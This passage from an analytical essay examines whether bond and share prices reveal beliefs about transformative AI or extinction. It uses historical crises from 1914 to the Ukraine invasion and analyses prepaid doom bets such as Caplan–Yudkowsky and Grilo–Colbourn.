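Members of that minority have little reason to bet on bonds in any case. Long-term yields depend on expected growth, but also on inflation, government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks, and any of these other factors can cause losses for an investor who is right about AI. The bet also has no date by which it must pay off. Someone who shorts a drug company before a trial knows roughly when the results will appear, but a 30-year bond's maturity date only determines when the government repays the loan, not when other investors change their minds about AI.

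Shares in AI companies avoid several of these problems. Evidence arrives every three months, when the companies report their sales, so other investors can change their minds gradually without accepting that AI will transform the economy. Buyers don't have to borrow or pay interest while they wait, and they can't lose more than they invested. Chow and colleagues think share prices are useless for forecasting transformative AI, but they accept in their replies under *AGI and the EMH* that shares could be a good way to make money from it.

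An investor can also bet on rising yields without shorting anything, by not owning long-term bonds. This costs almost nothing, and no broker can force the investor to stop. But if believers own 2% of the long-term bonds, they can sell only that 2%, and then they have no further effect on the price. Pension funds and banks hold government bonds partly because of regulations, and commenters on the post noted that their managers gain nothing personally by selling because of AI.

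In 2023, some very large investors did expect transformative AI. Chow and colleagues cited two of them in answer to the claim that traders weren't thinking about AI at all. Cathie Wood, an American fund manager, expected human-level AI within six to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to between 30% and 50% a year. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese company SoftBank, raised $100 billion for his Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. The idea was therefore no secret among investors, but Wood and Son invested in technology companies, so investors could have bet a large amount of capital on short timelines without much effect on government bonds.

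Chow and colleagues name only one person who made the trade they recommend, Paul Christiano. They don't give the size of his short position or when he opened it, so his profit or loss is unknown.

### Returns since January 2023

Someone who took the advice when the post appeared would have made money. The US 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, 2.75% on 31 March 2026 and 3.19% on 23 November 2026. For a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20, the rise to November would have reduced prices by about 27%. The fund would have earned roughly 9% in real interest over those four years, so its owners would have been about 20% poorer after inflation. A short-seller would have gained about 14% by the end of March 2026 and about 20% (5% a year) by November, before fees and any interest on the cash from the sale. These estimates are rough because they assume that all long-term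 real yields moved by the same amount.

AI shares did far better. Nvidia was worth roughly $360 billion at the end of 2022. By October 2025 its market value had passed $4 trillion, according to The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025), so its owners had made about 11 times their money. But Nvidia is easy to pick in hindsight. In January 2023, a commenter under the post by Chow and colleagues recommended AI shares and listed Microsoft, Samsung and the chip industry suppliers TSMC and ASML, but not Nvidia.

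Neither gain proves that the belief behind it was right. Even Halperin, who had reason to claim the rise in real yields as a success for the trade, attributes it mostly to monetary policy. A short-seller worried only about government debt would have made the same profit.

How much the profit should count as evidence for short timelines depends on how surprising it would have been if they were wrong. Suppose someone in 2023 gave short timelines a 10% chance, and thought a rise in yields of this size had a 50% chance if they were right and a 30% chance if they were wrong. After seeing the rise, that person should increase the 10% to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a modest change, because yields have often moved by a percentage point or two for ordinary reasons.

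Nvidia's rise is better evidence that AI has become a big business than that it will be transformative. The Japan Times reasonably takes the high valuations of AI companies as a sign that investors expect enormous profits, but a company can make enormous profits selling chips in an economy that grows at 3% a year. Transformative AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates, so a believer who bought Nvidia shares may have made a fortune from a moderately important technology and might have made less from a transformative one.

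The profits do give believers a larger share of capital. If believers with 2% of all capital had put a tenth of their money into Nvidia at the end of 2022, and nobody else's wealth had changed, they would have doubled their money by October 2025 and would own almost 4% of the total. The ticket on bondholders changing their minds would then cost about 3 cents instead of 2, even though no investor's beliefs had changed.

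## Asset prices under the threat of nuclear war, world war and pandemics

Investors have faced the prospect of mass death several times since 1914, and share and bond prices from those periods often look surprisingly stable. Investors may have thought a catastrophe was unlikely, seen no way to benefit from preparing for it, or not thought about it at all. Stable prices are a useful forecast only if investors had considered the danger and judged it small.

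### Government bonds in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary. By 4 August, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia, France and Britain were all at war. The historian Niall Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, used prices in London, then the world's largest capital market, to work out how far ahead investors saw this coming. Government bond yields moved as follows:

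| Date in 1914 | Britain | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | 3.90% | 4.71% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | 3.92% | 4.65% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | 3.92% | 4.94% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | 3.95% | 5.00% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | 4.11% | 5.13% |

Three weeks after the assassination, the British yield was slightly lower than before it. Only Austrian yields had risen noticeably, which suggests that investors were worried about a war in the Balkans but not about one between the great powers. Ferguson found no report of possible financial consequences in an English-language newspaper before 22 July, when one appeared on page 19 of the London *Times*.

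British government bonds then fell by about 6% in the last week of July 1914. Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July, the other continental exchanges had closed by 30 July, and London and New York followed the next day. London did not reopen until January 1915. Ferguson thinks that if the exchanges had stayed open, prices might have collapsed as badly as in 1929. From scattered trades made during the closure, he calculates that British government bonds had lost 9% by the end of the year and Austrian ones 23%. By 1920, investors who had held on to British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation.

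Investors could have profited from foreseeing the war, so a lack of potential gains can't explain the calm of early July. Someone in Britain who had moved into leading American shares just beforehand would have been 47% better off after inflation, on average, over the years from 1914 to 1923.

It is harder to say whether investors had ignored the danger or judged it small. They had certainly heard of it. Popular writers had imagined a German conquest of England, and the journalist Norman Angell had argued in a well-known book that war between the great powers no longer made economic sense. Ferguson concludes that people knew a great war was possible but had no basis for giving it a probability. He also argues that if well-informed financiers did not see the war coming, it can't have been as likely as most historians' accounts of its origins imply.

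That argument assumes that financiers were good at judging the chance of war, and the bond prices don't show that. Investors had reason to be relaxed, because earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans had not led to a general war and had barely moved the London bond market.

### How investors prepared for the next war

Investors were much quicker to anticipate war in the 1930s. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms manufacturer, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. The Bank of England was losing gold and dollars more than a year and a half before war broke out. Ferguson suggests that investors had allowed for the war at least one year ahead, and perhaps three.

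The Depression could also have lowered bond prices in those years, since it had led many governments to default or restrict payments abroad. But the general pattern fits the simple explanation that many investors remembered what had happened to European bonds after 1914. Ferguson tentatively suggests that such memories stop affecting behaviour after about 25 years.

Even investors who foresaw the war could not easily tell what to buy. British shares rose by 63% between September 1939 and May 1945, while American shares rose by only 6% in pounds. Investors had reason to expect American shares to do better, given the experience of 1914 and the fact that German bombers could reach London but not New York. Ferguson attributes this to changes in weapons and government controls between wars, which make the financial lessons of one war a poor guide to the next.

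### The influenza pandemic of 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 39 million people, or 2% of the world's population, according to *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020) by Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng. They used differences in flu deaths and war deaths across 43 countries to separate the effects of the pandemic from those of the First World War. They estimate that the flu reduced GDP by about 6% and consumption by about 8% in a typical country. They also found some evidence that higher flu death rates lowered real returns on shares and, especially, on short-term government bonds.

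Those are the returns investors received, which may differ from what they expected. If inflation turns out higher than lenders expected, their real return is low even if they demanded a high interest rate. The result therefore doesn't show whether fear of death made people less willing to lend. Interest rates from the time don't help much either, because governments were holding them down to pay for the war.

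American share prices showed little sign of alarm during the 1918 flu pandemic. The Dow Jones average ended the year about 10% higher than it began, even though the flu killed hundreds of thousands of Americans that year. People were already dying by the autumn, so investors can't have thought a pandemic unlikely, and most of them would survive to spend any profits. They may have paid more attention to the war, whose end in November gave them a good reason to buy shares.

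But investors may also have been right not to worry much about profits. The flu killed around 0.6% of Americans, less than a third of the world average. If economic losses were proportional to deaths, it would have lowered American GDP by about 2%, no worse than a mild recession. Share prices depend on what companies will earn, so they may not fall much even when a disease kills a great many people.

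### Covid-19

Investors in 2020 had far better information, but they still took weeks to react. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January. When Shanghai's stock exchange reopened on 3 February after the New Year holiday, shares fell by almost 8%. In the United States, the S&P 500 kept rising, reaching a record on 19 February. It started falling sharply after outbreaks in Italy and had lost 34% by 23 March. By August it had passed its February record.

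*1914 and 2020* (Ferguson, 2020) compares the first phase of the Covid-19 pandemic with the opening months of the First World War, which also brought financial panic and economic disruption. In both cases investors treated a danger as local until it was obviously spreading, and they could have gained by acting earlier. In 2020 the fund manager Bill Ackman spent $27 million on insurance against companies defaulting on their debts, and made $2.6 billion within weeks.

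The remaining explanations for the calm in early February are that investors thought a pandemic was unlikely or that they weren't paying attention. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related disease, in 2003, so investors could reasonably have expected them to contain this one too. If investors had put the chance of a global pandemic at 10%, they would have expected selling everything to be a mistake nine times out of ten. A single pandemic can't show whether 10% was a sensible estimate. The speed of the fall once it began is easier to criticise, because much of the information that frightened investors in late February had been public for weeks.

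The fall could have meant that investors expected lower profits, or that they wanted a higher return for taking risks. Niels Gormsen and Ralph Koijen separated these explanations using *dividend futures*, contracts whose value depends on the dividends that companies in a share index pay in a particular year. A share index is worth the combined value of all its future dividends. The futures show what investors will pay for the next few years' dividends, so the rest of the index's value must come from later ones.

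In *Coronavirus: Impact on Stock Prices and Growth Expectations* (2020), Gormsen and Koijen found that the prices of near-term dividends fell sharply, so investors expected a severe recession. But those dividends make up only a small part of the index's value. American companies were paying out about 2% of their share price each year, so losing two full years of dividends would have lowered share prices by only about 4%. Most of the fall therefore came from investors placing a lower value on later dividends. Share prices recovered in late March, after the central bank and Congress announced support for the economy, but expectations for the next year or two improved very little. This suggests that much of the fall reflected investors' temporary reluctance to take risks.

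Government bonds show even more clearly why beliefs can't be read directly from prices. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 1.9% at the start of the year to 0.54% on 9 March, as investors looked for safety. It then rose to 1.18% by 18 March, while the news about the disease was getting worse, because investors urgently needed cash and were selling even safe bonds. Hardly anyone would interpret that rise as a 6% chance of everyone dying within ten years, although that is the result the formula for extinction risk gives.

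### The Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He said the navy would stop further shipments of weapons to the island, and he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

US shares fell by 2.63% on the day after Kennedy's speech about the Cuban missile crisis, according to *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer 2021), a University of Chicago dissertation. They had fallen by 6.95% on a single day in May 1962, when there was no nuclear crisis. Treasury yields barely moved after the speech. *Time* reported that gold rose to its highest price of the year in London, and that speculators bought sugar, grain and copper because they expected shortages.

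The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014) points out that the S&P 500 was about as high at the end of the 13-day crisis as at the start, and suggests that the world may not have been so close to war. But the 13 days begin on 16 October, when Kennedy learned of the missiles, six days before the public did, and end with the news that the danger had passed. Share prices could have fallen and recovered in between, and the comparison would not show it. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, quote an estimate that prices fell by about 7% in total, most of which had been reversed by the time Khrushchev backed down.

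Investors also didn't know how bad things were. Ferguson notes that the public didn't know American nuclear forces were on the highest alert short of war, or that Kennedy was leaning towards an invasion. Even Kennedy didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against the invaders.

### Companies in likely target cities

Finer tested whether investors were thinking about nuclear destruction by comparing companies that a war would have affected differently. Government war planners and the public both expected the Soviet Union to attack the largest cities, so Finer took 601 companies and compared those headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas with the rest, allowing for differences in industry and in how their shares normally moved.

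On the day after Kennedy's speech, shares in the big-city companies fell 0.73 percentage points more than the others. Among the larger half of the companies, the gap was 0.99 points. The gap narrowed sharply on 9 November, just after the US government published photographs showing that the missiles were being removed.

Finer checked whether chance could explain the gap by randomly reassigning the companies to the big-city group or the other group 1,000 times. The random groups very rarely produced a gap as large as the real one, and few other days in a period of 1,000 trading days had one as large. The gap may understate how carefully investors distinguished between companies, because a firm headquartered in New York could have most of its factories somewhere safer.

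This is good evidence that investors were paying attention, although they do not seem to have considered every risk. Shares in companies based in thinly populated states with missile bases did not fall unusually far, even though planners expected heavy attacks there. That group contained only ten companies, so the result could easily be due to chance.

The gap also weakens Ferguson's explanation for the calm. He argues that the consequences of nuclear war were too horrible to fit into ordinary business calculations, and quotes *The Economist*'s report during the crisis that most investors had "simply sat tight". Burdekin and Siklos add that selling shares short is an odd way to prepare for near-total obliteration. Finer's results show that at least some investors did make calculations about a nuclear war, presumably because they expected shares in undamaged companies to be worth something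 afterwards. In a 1963 survey he cites, most Americans thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, although in another poll that year most put their own chances of surviving at 50% or less.

### Did investors underestimate the danger?

Finer also asked whether the overall fall in share prices was large enough to match investors' fear of nuclear war. From opinion polls and the number of earlier crises, he estimated that college graduates, who were more likely to own shares, would have given a crisis like this a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war. He then calculated how risk-averse investors must have been for that belief to produce the price changes he observed. Their risk aversion would have been 2.0 if they expected survivors to consume half as much as before, and 1.4 if they expected survivors to consume 90% less. Economists who study disasters usually assume 3 or more.

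He suggests that investors may have underreacted, that they may have minded risk less than economists think, or that the polls may be a poor measure of what investors believed. His data can't show which interpretation is right.

A small fall in share prices need not mean that investors see little risk of war. Suppose a nuclear war would kill half of all investors together with their heirs, and halve both the survivors' consumption and the dividends from their shares. If *σ* is 1, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to the survivors. The risk of such a war would not change the price of a government bond that still paid in full, because the doubled value of money would offset an investor's 50% chance of dying in the war. Shares would pay half as much, so each extra percentage point of war risk would lower their price by half a percent.

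With these invented numbers, a rise of about five percentage points in the chance of war would explain both the 2.63% fall in shares and the steady Treasury yields. By contrast, if investors saw a 1% chance of everyone dying within four weeks, the annual yield on a government bond with four weeks to run should rise by about 13 percentage points. But the bond's price would fall by only 1%, and in the earlier examples a household gained little by adjusting to a risk of that size.

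Burdekin and Siklos studied only the worst days for American, Canadian and Mexican shares. They found that greater uncertainty went with larger falls on those days in all three countries, and concluded that the crisis had a meaningful effect. However, they had no separate daily measure of uncertainty, so they calculated one from how extreme recent share price changes had been. Their result therefore partly uses price changes to explain price changes, which makes it weaker evidence about nuclear fear than Finer's comparison. The price changes themselves look unremarkable, and none of the 13 days was among the 20 worst for Mexican shares in the years they studied.

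Burdekin and Siklos also mention that birth rates rose in states near Cuba nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, a sign that people outside the stock market took the threat seriously. Raschky and Wang (2017) attribute the rise to people caring less about the future when they thought they might die. Burdekin and Siklos call the increase dramatic, although in Florida it was less than 0.2 births per thousand women.

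### Nuclear fears after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russian shares fell by about a third that day, and Moscow's stock exchange soon stopped trading shares for almost a month. The S&P 500 opened lower but ended the day up 1.5%. Three days later Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert, and the S&P 500 fell by only about 0.2% on the next trading day.

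Investors knew about the war and the nuclear threats. They may have thought that Russia was unlikely to use a nuclear weapon, or that it would use one only in Ukraine, which would do little damage to American companies. Or they may have seen no point in preparing for a nuclear war that reached the United States. American share prices would have looked much the same in each case.

The fear became more explicit on 6 October, when President Biden said that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. The S&P 500 fell by 2.8% the next day, slightly more than US shares had fallen after Kennedy's speech. But the government had published strong employment figures that morning, which led investors to expect higher interest rates, and financial reporters attributed the fall to those figures. The fall alone doesn't show how much either piece of news mattered. To separate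 their effects, a researcher would need something like Finer's comparison between companies that a nuclear war would harm by different amounts.

### Why none of these cases tests the pricing of extinction

Investors had good reason to think that most owners and most of their property would survive each of these disasters. The 1918 flu killed 2% of the world's population, and survivors inherited what the dead had owned. Even in 1962, most Americans expected their country to recover from a nuclear war. Chow and colleagues mention the work on target cities during the missile crisis, but say the available papers on disaster risk have severe limitations for their purposes.

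Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors tends to lower the yields on safe bonds, as it did in early March 2020, whereas fear of extinction should raise them. Even if investors had predicted every war and pandemic of the past century perfectly, that would show only that they respond well to dangers that make them save more, not that they spend more when they expect nobody to be left.

Finer's comparison can't detect a fear of extinction either, because it relies on war damaging some companies more than others. If investors had expected a war that killed everyone, the location of a company's headquarters wouldn't have mattered, and the gap would have disappeared. A gap of only 0.73 points could therefore mean that investors thought war was unlikely, or that they feared a war so destructive that a company in Nebraska would be no safer than one in New York.

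Investors who profited from past crises also had time to enjoy the money. Ackman closed his position within weeks and bought shares while they were cheap. Such profits are therefore weak evidence of how hard investors would work to foresee extinction.

### Missing histories

Price records exist only for crises that people survived. Imagine 100 worlds that each go through a nuclear crisis with a 30% chance of killing everyone, while their share prices barely move. Everyone dies in about 30 of them. In the rest, the crisis ends peacefully and historians later conclude that investors were sensible to stay calm. Every surviving world has the same record of steady prices followed by peace, and that record would look the same if the chance of extinction had been 1%.

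The Market Monetarist's argument has this problem if it treats the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis as support for what share prices seemed to imply. Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own survival as evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. Even if they can, it is weak evidence. Someone who thought a 1% risk and a 30% risk were equally plausible beforehand should, after surviving, raise the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to about 59%.

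A milder version of this problem affects disasters that leave survivors. Studies of long-run returns rely heavily on Britain and the United States, whose governments and stock exchanges survived both world wars. These studies can leave out losses like those Ferguson describes on Russian bonds. The new Bolshevik government defaulted in February 1918, and by the 1930s the bonds were nearly worthless. Exchanges also tend to close when prices would be most informative, as they did across Europe in 1914 and in Moscow in 2022.

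The choice of which crises to study also distorts the record, as survival does. Historians study July 1914 because it led to a world war, and pay much less attention to crises that ended without one. If they judged investors only by the disasters that happened, even perfectly calibrated investors would look complacent, because events with a 10% chance still happen about one time in ten. A fair test would also count the false alarms that investors correctly ignored. For extinction, the test could include only false alarms, because nobody would be left to study a real one.

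### Fast, visible threats and slow, unprecedented ones

Investors react quickly once a threat is public and its effects on particular companies are fairly clear. Within a day of Kennedy's speech, they were distinguishing between companies in likely target cities and companies elsewhere. Burdekin and Siklos describe other studies in which investors drew similar distinctions. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, shares in electricity companies with nuclear plants fell much further than shares in those without. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investors distinguished between airlines by how much cash they had to survive a slump in travel.

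Share prices revealed hidden facts about Challenger and the hydrogen bomb, but those of companies in likely target cities did not signal the Cuban missile crisis before officials announced it. Kennedy's advisers knew about the missiles for six days before the public did, yet Finer found that shares in big-city companies performed almost the same as others, even on 22 October, when rumours of a crisis were already lowering share prices.

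The size of a market's reaction is also less reliable than its speed. In March 2020 share prices fell by a third, then recovered within five months. Economists still can't say whether a fall of 2.63% in 1962 was too small. If an AI system caused a serious public accident, past experience suggests share prices would move within hours and investors would quickly work out which companies were most exposed. That experience gives much less reason to think the size of the overall fall would reveal the chance of something worse.

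Investors have a poor record of anticipating slow threats. They had years to think about a European war before 1914 but reacted only in the final week. American shares fell about four weeks after Wuhan was closed. Investors did anticipate the Second World War, but only after losing a great deal of money in the First, and many still bought the wrong shares. They would have no earlier extinction to learn from. Long-term interest rates would have to reflect a danger that is both slow and unprecedented, and investors did not price that kind of danger years ahead in any of these cases.

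## Doom bets paid upfront

Two people who disagree about AI extinction can make a prepaid doom bet with each other, without waiting for investors to notice the danger. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum only if people are still alive at the deadline.

The economist Garett Jones described this kind of bet on the economics site Econlib in 2012 and called it an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist takes money upfront, as an insurer does, but pays out only if there is no disaster. Jones suggested that someone who received $1 could promise to repay $2 after 12 years if they had collateral (property that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay). Without collateral, they might have to promise $4. These repayments are equivalent to annual interest of about 6% and 12%. He thought the hard part would be convincing anyone that the pessimist would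 repay.

### The 2017 bet

The best-known bet of this kind is between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Under the bet's rules, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky would therefore not win if a war killed 99% of people, or if an AI ruled the survivors forever. He wins if no such humans are left and an AI outside human control is using most of the resources humanity could have had in space for things of little human value. He loses if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control, but not if somebody builds an AI and recklessly releases it.

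Under the rules, Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir has to pay, provided they have inherited more than $200 from him. Caplan said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

### What the terms imply about the chance of doom

Repaying twice the original sum after 13 years amounts to real interest of about 5.5% a year. The pessimist has a chance of never having to repay, so the loan may be worth taking even at a high rate.

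The break-even probability is the chance of doom at which the pessimist is indifferent between taking the bet and doing nothing. Let *p* be the chance of doom before the deadline, *T* the number of years, and *r* the yearly real return the pessimist gets from having the money early. The $100 is then worth 100 × (1 + *r*)^*T* by the deadline. The pessimist repays $200 only if the world survives, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The two sides balance when

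*100 × (1 + r)^T = (1 − p) × 200*

For any prepaid bet, this gives

*break-even probability = 1 − (1 + r)^T × (paid now ÷ repaid later)*

If *r* is zero, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of doom by 2030. At 2%, having the money early is worth more to him, so he breaks even at 35%. At 7%, the $100 would be worth about $241 by 2030, and the break-even probability is below zero. Even someone who saw no chance of doom would then accept, because they would be borrowing at 5.5% and earning 7%.

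The formula assumes that the pessimist benefits from the money before the world ends. Someone who left the $100 in the bank until 2030 would get no benefit from it if the world ended then.

That is also why Caplan's side of the bet reveals little about his fear of AI. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, the end of the world would have made those savings worthless too, so the bet matters to him only if the world survives. In that case, he gains if 5.5% is more than he could have earned elsewhere. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined, so someone terrified of AI could have made the same bet, provided they trusted Yudkowsky to pay.

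A similar problem arises on the pessimist's side. If Yudkowsky had $100 in savings earning 2%, spending it in 2017 would have left him $129 poorer in 2030, whereas under the bet he would owe Caplan $200. Spending the savings is cheaper whatever the chance of doom, and so is borrowing from a bank at less than 5.5%. The bet is therefore attractive only to a pessimist who has no cheaper way to get money early.

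The economist Robin Hanson had objected to an earlier version of the idea, saying that such bets would just reveal interest rates. In *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion of Jones's proposal, one reader thought Hanson had "kinda killed it". That is slightly too strong, since not everyone can borrow cheaply. But an observer can't work out what either side believes about doom without knowing what else they could have done with the money.

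### Two shorter bets with Greg Colbourn

Bets with closer deadlines reveal more, because interest has less time to build up. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes one that is also much larger. Vasco Grilo, who donates mostly to charity projects he considers highly cost-effective, put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Greg Colbourn, an investor, expected human-level AI within five years and thought it had about a 90% chance of leading to doom.

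Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt AI development. Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo currently prefers The Humane League, an animal charity. The payment is due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

Doubling the money in three years and eight months is equivalent to real interest of about 21% a year. That would be a very expensive loan for someone sure of surviving, but Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to repay. At those odds, he would receive €10,000 and repay €10,000 on average. Grilo notes that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after the deadline, so Colbourn expected a small loss.

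In 2026 Colbourn made another bet, with Caplan, who paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The other terms are the same as in the 2017 bet. Caplan considers the new bet a much better deal for him, because he doubles his money in less than four years. He argues that pessimists should also like it better, since AI has developed faster than most people expected in 2017. This bet and the original one with Yudkowsky are both still open.

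| Bet | Real interest rate | Break-even probability if *r* = 0% | If *r* = 2% | If *r* = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | below zero |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 3.7 years | 21% | 50% | 46% | 36% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, just under 4 years | at least 19% | 50% | 46% | about 35% |

The shorter bets could be good evidence of a strong belief in doom, because few people with ordinary investments would borrow at 20% unless they thought they had a fair chance of not repaying. But a bettor might expect not to repay for other reasons, or might benefit from the bet in other ways.

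### Whether the pessimist will pay

Grilo had to consider the risk that Colbourn would default. He thought he could earn 5% a year after inflation by investing in global shares, which is what they returned on average from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 over the length of the bet. To match that, he needed to receive on average at least 60% of the promised €20,000, and he expected to receive 90%.

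The 2017 bet would stop being worthwhile for Caplan at a much lower risk of default. Invested at 5% a year, his $100 would grow to $189 by 2030, so he would need to be about 94% sure of getting his $200 for the bet to do as well. A reader of his post thought the outcome depended mainly on whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

Pessimists may be especially likely to default, because anyone who expects the world to end has a reason to spend everything beforehand. In *Betting on bad futures*, one reader pointed out that a sensible lender would foresee this and refuse to lend. Another replied that the pessimist could still work to repay the debt, although bankruptcy might prevent the lender from collecting. Working off the debt is realistic for $200, but less so for several years' income.

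Colbourn answered that he valued his public reputation more than the amounts he was betting. Reputation is useful security for a bet on extinction because the debt falls due only if people are still around to think badly of someone who doesn't pay. One commenter objected that a person who was almost certain of doom might reasonably spend the money on preventing it and worry about their reputation later. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was perhaps 60% doomed, which left him plenty of reason to care about the future. He also said that using up common resources for short-term gain had created the danger from AI.

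The possibility of default also makes the pessimist's beliefs harder to infer, because the terms they will accept depend on their chance of never repaying, for whatever reason. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of doom and, if the world survives, a 40% chance that they will go bankrupt or refuse to pay. They have only a 48% chance of repaying (80% of 60%), so they would accept the same two-for-one terms as someone who was certain to repay if the world survived but thought the chance of doom was 52%.

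### Collateral

Collateral would protect the optimist, but it can remove the pessimist's benefit from the bet. To receive €10,000 with cash as security, Colbourn might have had to lock up €20,000 until the deadline. If he expected to die before then, he would not expect to get that money back. As a commenter on his bet with Grilo told him, he would have done better to give PauseAI €10,000 of his own money and keep the rest.

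A house is more suitable as security because the pessimist can keep living in it. The pessimist then has both the house and the optimist's money until the deadline. They can't sell the house and spend all the proceeds in that time, but someone who needs a place to live probably wouldn't have sold it anyway.

Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to pay if he lost. He also considered using the house as collateral, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He could have placed money with a third party, but both sides would have had to trust that party. Automated contracts using cryptocurrency would have required collateral worth much more than the debt, in case the currency lost value. Grilo instead relied on what he knew about Colbourn and on financial information Colbourn gave him.

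These obstacles are mostly practical. A bank can enforce a mortgage, so two people could in principle draw up a secure doom bet. But legal fees that are reasonable for a house purchase could easily exceed what either side expects to gain from a bet of a few thousand dollars.

### Pessimists who don't want the money

Extra cash isn't much use to someone who already has enough to live on and is working to prevent a catastrophe, so the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for other stakes. In Kokotajlo (2020), *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, he suggested paying people whose AI timelines were longer than his to promise that, if they later came to agree with him, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform. He also suggested paying them to spend two hours discussing the disagreement with him.

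The first of these would help the pessimist persuade others, but only if the other person changed their mind while there was still time. The second would give the pessimist something immediately, but it isn't really a bet, since the payment doesn't depend on who is right.

Another answer is to give the money to charity. Even if Colbourn had no personal use for Grilo's €10,000, PauseAI could spend it on campaigning. Colbourn thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than one twice as large in 2028, because it might help to prevent or at least delay doom.

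That is a good reason for him to make the bet, but it makes the bet poor evidence of how likely he thought doom was before 2028. If money in 2024 was worth more than twice as much to him as money in 2028, the break-even probability was below zero, so he would have gained from accepting even if he thought he was certain to repay. Colbourn added that he expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if the world survived, which gave him another reason to borrow at 21%. He valued early donations so highly because he thought dangerous AI was close, but someone who expected it in 2029 could have valued them just as much.

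### Small stakes

Another reader of Caplan's post complained that $100 was trivial compared with what Yudkowsky would earn over 13 years. A bet this small can't show that either side has thought carefully, because losing it costs so little.

Even sincere pessimists have little to gain from a small bet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of doom, and the only benefit they get from having the money early is the chance of not repaying it. A $100 bet at two-for-one is worth $20 to them ($100 minus a 40% chance of repaying $200). They might reasonably decide that $20 isn't worth keeping track of a debt for 13 years.

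Larger bets are worth more, but their value grows more slowly than their size. Suppose there are only two years, this person earns $50,000 in each, doom may come between the two years, *σ* is 1 and saving is impossible. The best amount to take from the optimist is then about $3,600, and the whole bet is worth about as much to the person as an extra $370 in the first year. For someone 90% sure of doom, the best amount is about $18,200.

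So anyone who sincerely expects doom and can find a trustworthy opponent should probably bet more than $100. The same calculation shows that pessimists don't have to bet everything they own to be consistent, because a person who is 60% sure of doom still sees a 40% chance of needing money afterwards.

### Publicity, superstition and donations

The 2017 bet is particularly hard to interpret because Yudkowsky said it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He commented under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one on a computer playing the board game Go and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky jokingly hoped to use this record to save the world by getting Caplan to bet that it would survive.

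In the same comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a loan after the world ends. He thought it could still be useful for putting two well-known people's predictions on record. If people are still alive in 2030, everyone who has heard of the bet will know that Yudkowsky lost. That could hurt his reputation much more than his finances, although Yudkowsky's own comment makes it easier for him to say that he never really expected to win.

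Colbourn openly wanted publicity, and said the bet would be a success if it persuaded even one more person to worry about AI as much as he did. One commenter thought it was slightly bad to present a bet as a test of beliefs while being willing to lose money on it to promote a cause. Colbourn replied that he didn't expect to lose money, because of the chance of doom and his hopes for his investments. He would also have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger completely, since betting against someone from his own community made the disagreement look smaller.

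Publicity isn't always a sign of insincerity. Colbourn was trying to warn people about something he apparently believed, and he risked €20,000 to do it. But the publicity still counts as a benefit of the bet. If he would have paid €3,000 for the attention, he received €13,000 of benefits instead of €10,000. With *r* at zero, that lowers his break-even probability from 50% to 35%.

Grilo had a charitable motive too. He had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think donations could do more good for animals. He calculated that the bet would increase donations to animal welfare by about $8,700, allowing for some risk of default. He had good reason to accept as long as he expected to be repaid.

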